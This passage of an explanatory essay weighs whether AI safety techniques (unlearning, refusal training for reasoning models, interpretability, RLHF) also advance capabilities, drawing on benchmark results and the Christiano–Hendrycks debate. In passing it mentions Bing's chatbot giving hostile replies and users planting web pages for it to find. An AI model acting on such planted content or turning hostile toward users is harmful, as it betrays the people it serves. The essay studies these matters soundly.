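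The tests could still have missed a small loss, and the experiment covers one model size. The unfiltered model was also weak by current standards, because the team stopped training once it reached 50% on hazardous biology and saved the remaining compute for the filtering experiments. Ouyang and colleagues mention a 2021 study of another kind of filtering, in which Ngo and colleagues removed documents that made certain harmful phrases likely. The resulting models wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse at modelling language.

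Research on unlearning has moved to larger models more slowly than the industry has. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes a newer method, still describes Zephyr-7B as the standard model for WMDP experiments and MMLU as the check on general knowledge.

### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest losses occur in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three such models, all with 32 billion parameters and built on the same Qwen model, on 1,000 examples each of refusing harmful questions. They used two kinds of example: DirectRefusal, which pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning before the answer.

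They measured reasoning with competition mathematics problems (AIME24 and MATH500) and GPQA. For safety, they asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had another model judge which answers were harmful. The table shows the results for one of the three models, s1.1-32B.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
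| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips. It nearly eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average reasoning score, leaving it lower than before the model was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the average score by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers almost a third of the time.

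The SafeChain paper reported that SafeChain could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite. Both results could be partly noise. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so the drop from 40% to 30% is three questions. On another model, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by one point, or about two questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that this model lost less because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own way of reasoning. DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by 15 to 23 points on all three models, which is much too large a drop to be noise.

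These results also allow a rough version of the trend-line test. Among the original Qwen model and the three reasoning models, a higher GPQA score always goes with a larger share of harmful answers. A straight line through those four points gives the expected share of harmful answers at each GPQA score.

| Model and training | GPQA | Harmful answers expected from the line | Actual harmful answers |
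|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 1% | 0.8% |
| LIMO, DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek, DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 14% | 6.3% |
| s1.1, SafeChain | 51.5% | 41% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek, SafeChain | 54.5% | 48% | 42.1% |
| LIMO, SafeChain | 41.4% | 16% | 30.5% |

On two of the three models, DirectRefusal made the model about as safe as the line predicts for a model that reasons so badly. SafeChain did better than the line on two models, but on LIMO it lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and didn't reduce harmful answers. A line through four models is weak evidence, and two of the treated models lie beyond its lower end. Even so, a harmful-answer rate near zero is weak evidence of differential progress when the same training has destroyed much of the model's ability.

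It isn't clear which part of the training causes the damage. DirectRefusal may have taught the models to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. A control model trained on harmless questions with the same short reasoning would help separate that effect from the effect of learning to refuse. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so brevity alone may not be the cause.

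Researchers have since proposed many ways to reduce the tax. The same 2026 paper lists several, including examples that prompt a model to use safety knowledge it already has and a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) fine-tunes the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that can be checked.

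*SAVeR²* measures the effect on capabilities only for reasoning, and counts that effect as a tax only when it is negative. Under this definition, a large gain in reasoning and no change both count as no tax.

### Does the correlation predict the capability effect?

The table compares the techniques. The correlations are the ones that Ren and colleagues found for the same metric or a related one.

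| Technique and model | Safety effect | Capability effect | Capabilities correlation of the safety metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, 13 million to 52 billion parameters | Better choices between responses, less toxic text | Coding worse in small models, better in the two largest; small loss on Lambada | Not known |
| RLHF, 13 million to 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers find answers more helpful and less harmful | Loss in small models; gain in the two largest, but only without worked examples | 62.1% (Chatbot Arena) to 78.7% (MT-Bench) |
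| RLHF with pretraining mix, GPT-3 175B | True and informative answers: +43.8 points | SQuAD +0.2, DROP −1.9, translation −3.2, HellaSwag +2.9 | 81.2% (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) |
| Inference-time intervention, LLaMA-7B | True and informative answers: +13.0 points | MMLU +4.5; worse at predicting text | 81.2% (TruthfulQA, multiple choice) |
| CUT unlearning, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B | Hazardous biology: −36.2 and −45.4 points | MMLU −1.5 and −3.9 | −87.5% (WMDP, biosecurity) |
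| Data filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | Low hazardous knowledge that is hard to restore | No loss observed | −87.5% (WMDP, biosecurity) |
| DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: −59.6 points | Average reasoning score −30.9 | Not known |
| SafeChain, s1.1-32B | Harmful answers: −29.6 points | Average reasoning score −7.1 | Not known |

In these cases, a safety metric's correlation with capabilities is a poor guide to how a technique affects capabilities. RLHF and inference-time intervention both raised TruthfulQA scores, but RLHF lowered translation scores and had mixed effects elsewhere, while inference-time intervention raised scores on three question-answering tests and made text prediction worse. In Bai's experiment, the effect of RLHF changed sign with model size, which no single correlation could predict. WMDP has the strongest correlation in the table, but the techniques that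 target it had small or no observed effects on MMLU.

Less capable models look safer on WMDP, and CUT made the models it was applied to slightly less capable, so the correlation and the ablation agree in sign. A plausible reason is that virology and hazardous biology overlap, and a method that removes knowledge of one will tend to remove some knowledge of the other. The correlation doesn't predict the size of the loss, though.

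Only five of the table's eight rows have a known or approximate correlation, and those five involve just three kinds of metric. Ren and colleagues calculated the correlations from chat models available in 2024, but several of the treated models were base models or much older. The largest treated model was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and no other experiment used a model with more than 52 billion parameters. The teams also used different capability tests, so a 4-point gain in one row isn't comparable to a 4-point loss in another.

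## Capability effects beyond the treated model, and how to weigh them

An ablation doesn't measure how the research behind a technique affects other people's models. Another developer may use a safety researcher's idea to build something more capable, or a safety technique may make a product good enough to attract billions of dollars. But someone else might soon have made the same discovery anyway, in which case the research only made it happen sooner. People who have tried to estimate these effects disagree widely.

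### Ideas that others build on

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, partly so that developers can check whether a model is safe. Much of it produces explanations rather than techniques, so there is nothing to ablate, but those explanations can still help someone build a better model.

The best-known example starts with *induction heads*, attention heads that look back for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and reaches "Captain" a second time, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely. In a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers gave six lines of evidence that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. They called the evidence circumstantial.

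In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this work to improve state space models, a rival to the Transformer. In a Transformer, attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model carries a running summary forward instead, and its computation only slightly more than doubles. But state space models were worse at language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested small models on two artificial tasks that the induction-heads researchers had linked to in-context learning. In one, associative recall, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and should answer "2".

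| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |

H3 combines two state space models by multiplication. One stores the last few words, so the layer can detect that "a" came just before "2". The other keeps the 2 for the rest of the text, and a final multiplication outputs it when "a" appears again. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the Transformer's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. Fu and colleagues scaled the hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. It predicted text better than Transformers of the same size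 and generated text 2.4 times as fast.

So a paper that changed no model helped to produce a more efficient architecture. Its share of the credit is harder to judge, because the design also borrows from linear attention, an earlier attempt to make attention more efficient, and researchers working on state space models already knew that their models lagged behind.

Around the time H3 appeared, Hendrycks told Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, that he couldn't name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability. H3 isn't a counterexample, because a 2.7-billion-parameter model was far from the state of the art. In later forum discussions of the case, one participant argued that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, but none of those advances had lasted as models grew. He added that this record is a weak guide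 because so few advances of any kind last, and that a single one that did could have a very large effect.

The idea did last beyond H3. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state space models, describes H3 as the first to close most of the gap with attention, and explains that a year later "selectivity" replaced its fixed construction with one that depends on the input. Selectivity is the central feature of Mamba, the best-known state space model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that induction heads directly influenced selectivity. They argue that interpretability has practical uses, so they have some reason to see a strong link, but H3 makes their claim plausible.

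Such cases are probably rare. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences on language processing and surveyed 138 people in the field. Researchers outside interpretability often cited interpretability research and thought it important to their own work. But in Orgad and colleagues' reading, the influence was mostly conceptual, and most citations didn't credit interpretability with a change to training or architecture.

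### Interpretability used to improve models

More direct uses have appeared since. Orgad and colleagues cite Agia and colleagues (2025), who used influence functions to estimate how much each training example helps or harms a model. By picking out harmful demonstrations, Agia's team trained robots to state-of-the-art performance on 33% of the original data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable from the start. Users can trace the influence of parts of the prompt, human-understandable concepts and training data on any stretch of its output. The model is competitive with open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute. That resembles a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to 16, but the comparison is with other developers' models, which differ in much besides interpretability. An ablation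 would require training the same model without the interpretability constraint.

In a third case, an ablation would miss the most important part. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to estimate whether a claim was false and whether a correction had fixed it. They then used these estimates as the reward in reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. With the probes also monitoring its output, Google's Gemma-3-12B became 58% less likely to hallucinate. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims initially, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from the drop in later errors when corrections were inserted into the text as the model wrote it.

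Performance on standard benchmarks held up, so by the tests in an ordinary ablation this is safety work with little effect on capabilities. But the reward cost about a ninetieth as much per correction as the stronger model with web search that Prasad and colleagues used as their source of truth. They present the method as a general way to train models on open-ended tasks, where checking an answer is expensive. If it works for other tasks, developers could use it to make models better at research or writing, and testing Gemma would not reveal those gains.

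Ordinary architecture research produces similar insights, which makes it harder to say what interpretability adds. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a simple gate on the output of attention raised MMLU scores by up to 2 points. The paper also examines why the gate helps, and finds that one kind of gate removes the "attention sink", the tendency of Transformers to give too much weight to the first few words of a text.

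Some safety researchers conclude that interpretability findings should mostly stay private. One argument is that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities are easier, so any dual-use finding will mostly help capabilities researchers. A reply in the same discussion disputed this conclusion, arguing that if there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more adds little, while a single workable approach to a problem nobody knows how to solve could be very valuable. Others defended open publication because it attracts academics to the field and lets them build on each other's results.

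A compromise is to aim the research more narrowly. Studying how a model represents its goals is less likely to help someone design better architectures than studying how Transformers learn in general. But narrow research only answers questions that safety researchers already know to ask.

### RLHF, ChatGPT and $10 billion

The dispute over RLHF is more about money than ideas. RLHF had mixed effects on academic test scores in ablations, but it may have helped turn language models into a mass-market product. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

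That month, Christiano defended his 2017 to 2020 work on RLHF in an essay. He argued that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue at the time, that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. In general, he expected safety researchers to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because they were few and weren't trying to speed it up.

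A critic in the comments replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and put its effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. When pressed, he showed how he could reach that figure:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year.
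3. About half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depends on which products succeed.
4. Ten billion dollars is 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano at first objected that if every important event had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. He later pointed out that this objection is flawed because independent effects partly cancel, so their squares add up rather than the effects themselves. A hundred independent events that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of only √100 × $10 billion = $100 billion.

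Once he understood how broadly the critic defined investment, he was willing to accept $10 billion, which is 2% to 5% of the total. He guessed that a rise of that size in total investment would bring advanced AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought this money went more directly towards advanced AI than most investment did, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

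Both estimates are for ChatGPT's release. To get the effect of RLHF, one has to multiply by the share of ChatGPT's success that depended on it. The critic put the share at 50% or more. Christiano gave no number, but thought that supervised tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. If that means a share of, say, 10%, the gap between them grows:

| | Christiano | Critic |
|---|---|---|
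| Speed-up from ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share due to RLHF | 10% (illustrative) | 50% |
| Speed-up due to RLHF | 1–3 days | 4–8 weeks |

Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it free and easy to try, and released it when most people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. The critic answered that earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive or controversial things, which RLHF made much easier to control.

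### Two natural experiments

Two OpenAI models seemed to offer a test. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them.

This ablation is imperfect. OpenAI generally trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the later model may have benefited from better data or other new methods, which would exaggerate the effect of RLHF. OpenAI had also already tuned the baseline, text-davinci-002, on answers that reviewers rated highly, so the comparison would understate the value of human feedback in general. It does suit the narrower question of whether RLHF beats imitation.

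The tests may also not have measured what mattered commercially. As one commenter noted, average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. A company worried about its reputation cares a great deal about that behavior. If RLHF mainly prevents embarrassing answers, two models could have similar benchmark scores even though only one is fit to release.

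The critic thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed this. Soon after its release in February 2023, it became notorious for hostile replies to users. He believed another writer's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method gave a product nobody could sell. But others thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even older models without RLHF didn't. It could also search the web, and users planted pages for it to find.

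Even a proper experiment, which would launch two versions of ChatGPT with the same base model, interface and price but train only one with RLHF, could not measure the effect on investment, because investors would see both versions. The decision to release a model is also separate from the research. Christiano pointed out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without public excitement. He thought critics should object to companies generating hype, not to safety research that makes products more useful.

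### Would others have done it anyway?

If someone else would have made a discovery six months later, publishing it today speeds up progress by at most six months. Christiano's defence of RLHF relies partly on this point. One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, if RLHF was coming anyway, his work on it did no good either. Christiano answered that most scientific work has its effect by making things happen sooner. He wanted RLHF early so that researchers could start on harder problems that build on it, such as debate, before it became commercially important.

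This favours RLHF only if the early start helped safety more than it helped capabilities. The critic doubted that others were close behind. He said that before ChatGPT, the only other capabilities-focused lab with an RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people. Christiano thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would have turned to RLHF or something equally good even without him.

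*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects the argument that others would soon do the same work. Conjecture argues that few researchers work at the frontier, so even an obvious idea may go unused for a long time. For example, a small group of players of the text game AI Dungeon knew about chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, for some years before it spread. Conjecture also argues that if every alignment researcher excused small accelerations in this way, the accelerations would add up. It adds that because progress is roughly exponential, a small early step could have large consequences later.

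The last point is a claim about mathematics, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed it in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. Suppose capabilities C grow exponentially at rate k, and a discovery suddenly multiplies them by 1 + ε. The time saved, Δ, is how long ordinary growth would have taken to do the same:

$$e^{k\Delta} = 1 + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta = \frac{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}{k}$$

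By this formula, the time saved doesn't depend on when the discovery happens. If capabilities double every year, a 10% jump saves 0.14 years, or about seven weeks, whether it comes one year or ten years before dangerous AI. The capability gap between the two curves widens over time, but they stay the same number of weeks apart. Commenters also noted that the "small" increase in Conjecture's graph was about a doubling of capabilities, which would take the whole field one doubling time to achieve.

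Conjecture's claim can hold if growth is faster than exponential. One commenter suggested a hyperbolic model, where the growth rate rises with capabilities (dC/dt = kC²) and C becomes infinite after a time 1/(kC). A 10% jump in C then divides the remaining time by 1.1, which shortens it by about 11 months if ten years are left and by about two months if two years are left. So whether early spillovers matter more than late ones depends on the shape of the curve, which might well steepen if AI systems take over AI research.

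Christiano also thought that progress now partly slows progress later. If people underestimate what existing systems can do, they invest less, and a gap called an *overhang* builds up. Once they discover it, progress catches up quickly. In his example, making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year. The world would lose a year at today's level of AI and gain half a year at a later one. The two balance if the later time is twice as valuable, because researchers can then study systems closer to the dangerous ones.

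In 2023, he still thought faster progress was probably harmful overall. Conjecture argues that closing an overhang is the same as discovering new capabilities, and that nobody has a theory that predicts which capabilities are safe.

### Does commercial value count as capability?

Hendrycks and Christiano disagreed about what safety researchers should be trying to avoid. Hendrycks listed several areas that improve safety without general capabilities externalities, including most work on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and honesty. Christiano replied that unreliable systems and confident falsehoods are major obstacles to selling AI products, so making practical systems more robust or honest would make them more valuable and bring in money.

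Hendrycks distinguished making a model more valuable from making it better at a broad range of tasks. He agreed that safer products might sell better and so speed up AI a little, but thought this effect was small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. He also thought that counting every such effect would rule out too much, since even warning people about AI risk draws attention and investment to AI, and that isn't a reason to stop warning them.

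A narrow definition is useful because researchers can test whether work meets it. But Hendrycks also blamed OpenAI's InstructGPT work for bringing ChatGPT forward and causing billions of dollars to flow into AI. That complaint is partly about investment, which his definition leaves out. It is still consistent with his definition because his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, both of which InstructGPT improved. Someone who leaves these off the list would have to count the investment separately or not at all.

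Christiano saw the broad definition as a reason to worry less about capabilities externalities. If "capabilities" covers anything that makes AI more useful in the short term, he argued, avoiding those externalities would rule out much of the most realistic safety work and delay AI progress only slightly.

Companies are also more likely to do the work themselves when it has commercial value. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) note that alignment matters both commercially and for safety, and advise governments and others acting in the public interest to support the alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse.

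### Ratio or net value?

The two also disagreed about how to choose between projects. Hendrycks described the underlying goal as improving the ratio of safety to capabilities, but thought researchers should in practice aim for minimal capabilities externalities. Christiano preferred to subtract:

$$\text{net value} = \text{safety progress} - X \times \text{acceleration}$$

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety progress. He gave the example of a project with 1 unit of safety progress and no acceleration, and another with 10 units of safety progress and 1 of acceleration. Suppose each takes the same team one year.

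| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 1 | 10 |
| Acceleration | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio | Infinite | 10 |
| Net value if X = 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Net value if X = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Net value if X = 15 | 1 | −5 |

Ranking the projects by ratio always puts A first, however small its benefit, while ranking them by net value puts B first as long as X is below 9. This comparison assumes that both projects take equal effort. If B took ten times as much work, and enough projects like A were available, the team could do ten of those instead and get the same safety progress with no acceleration.

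Hendrycks argues for the stricter rule because researchers have to estimate the acceleration themselves, and they have strong reasons to underestimate it, since capabilities work brings money and prestige. Suppose X is 5 and the team believes project B causes 1 unit of acceleration when it causes 3. The team expects a net value of 10 − 5 = 5 but gets 10 − 15 = −5. A team that accepts only projects with almost no measurable externality is less likely to make this mistake.

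But the stricter rule has a drawback even when everyone follows it honestly. Christiano argued that giving up 30% of safety topics is much worse than doing 30% less of everything, because it sends researchers into areas where others have already done the easiest work. He guessed it was at least two to four times worse. He had more sympathy for a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner in order to study them. Building them deliberately advances capabilities, and much of the research can wait until the models exist anyway, whereas a general ban on capability externalities would leave some safety problems unstudied indefinitely.

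### Christiano's estimate

In a comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano tried to put a number on the total. His estimate is the product of three factors:

| Factor | Meaning | His value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Researchers working on existential safety, as a share of all AI researchers | 1% or 10% |
| B | How much they speed up capabilities if they ignore externalities, compared with working on capabilities directly | 10% |
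| C | Harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, compared with the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month | 10 |

Suppose AI researchers together produce a month of capabilities progress every month, and safety researchers add A × B months to that. With A at 10%, they add 0.01 months per month, or nearly four days a year. Each month of acceleration cancels C months of safety research, so four days cancel about 1.2 months. Safety researchers produce 12 months of safety research that year, so the externalities cancel 10% of its value, or 1% if A is 1%.

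Christiano's own figure was nearer 1%, partly because he thought research accounts for less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer. He attributed the rest to things like better chips and experience with products.

Because the factors are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the answer. What matters is how far each could plausibly be from his value. He says C depends on how many other things are as important as safety research in reducing the risk, such as governments preparing for it, and asks whether there are 2, 10 or 100. He also says that other people in the safety community seem to put B at around 1, or even 10 for good alignment work. Taking each of these in turn gives:

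| Assumption changed | Cost if A = 1% | Cost if A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None (B = 10%, C = 10) | 1% | 10% |
| C = 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| C = 100 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 1 | 10% | 100% |
| B = 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, the harm cancels the whole benefit. The values of B that people defend differ by a factor of 100, compared with 50 for C and 10 for A, so B matters most. Christiano also called it the most substantive disagreement. One participant in his exchange with Hendrycks argued for a high B, saying that safety researchers think harder about what advanced AI will look like and so have unusually valuable ideas. Christiano thought most such ideas were irrelevant to progress, which had come mainly from building bigger models. He believed that safety-minded people had sped up AI mostly on purpose, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

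C could also be too low. Some researchers think alignment has to proceed in sequence because each step depends on the one before, while many teams can work on capabilities in parallel. If so, extra safety researchers can't make up for lost months. Christiano disagreed, and expected C to rise anyway as the rest of the world began to respond to AI.

The formula also assumes that safety research works. Christiano suspected that many people who worry about externalities really doubt this, and thought they should say so, since useless research would be a waste even without externalities. The doubt still affects the estimate, because if only a tenth of safety research reduces the risk, externalities that would have offset 10% of its benefit offset all of it.

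Finally, B is an average, and spillovers are probably very uneven. If 99 of 100 equally useful safety projects have a B of 0.05 and one has a B of 5, the average is just under 0.1, almost the same as Christiano's value. With A at 10% and C at 10, externalities cancel 5% of the value of the 99 projects, but the last project does five times as much harm as good and accounts for about half of all the harm. Christiano allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation, and critics of RLHF think it was such a case.
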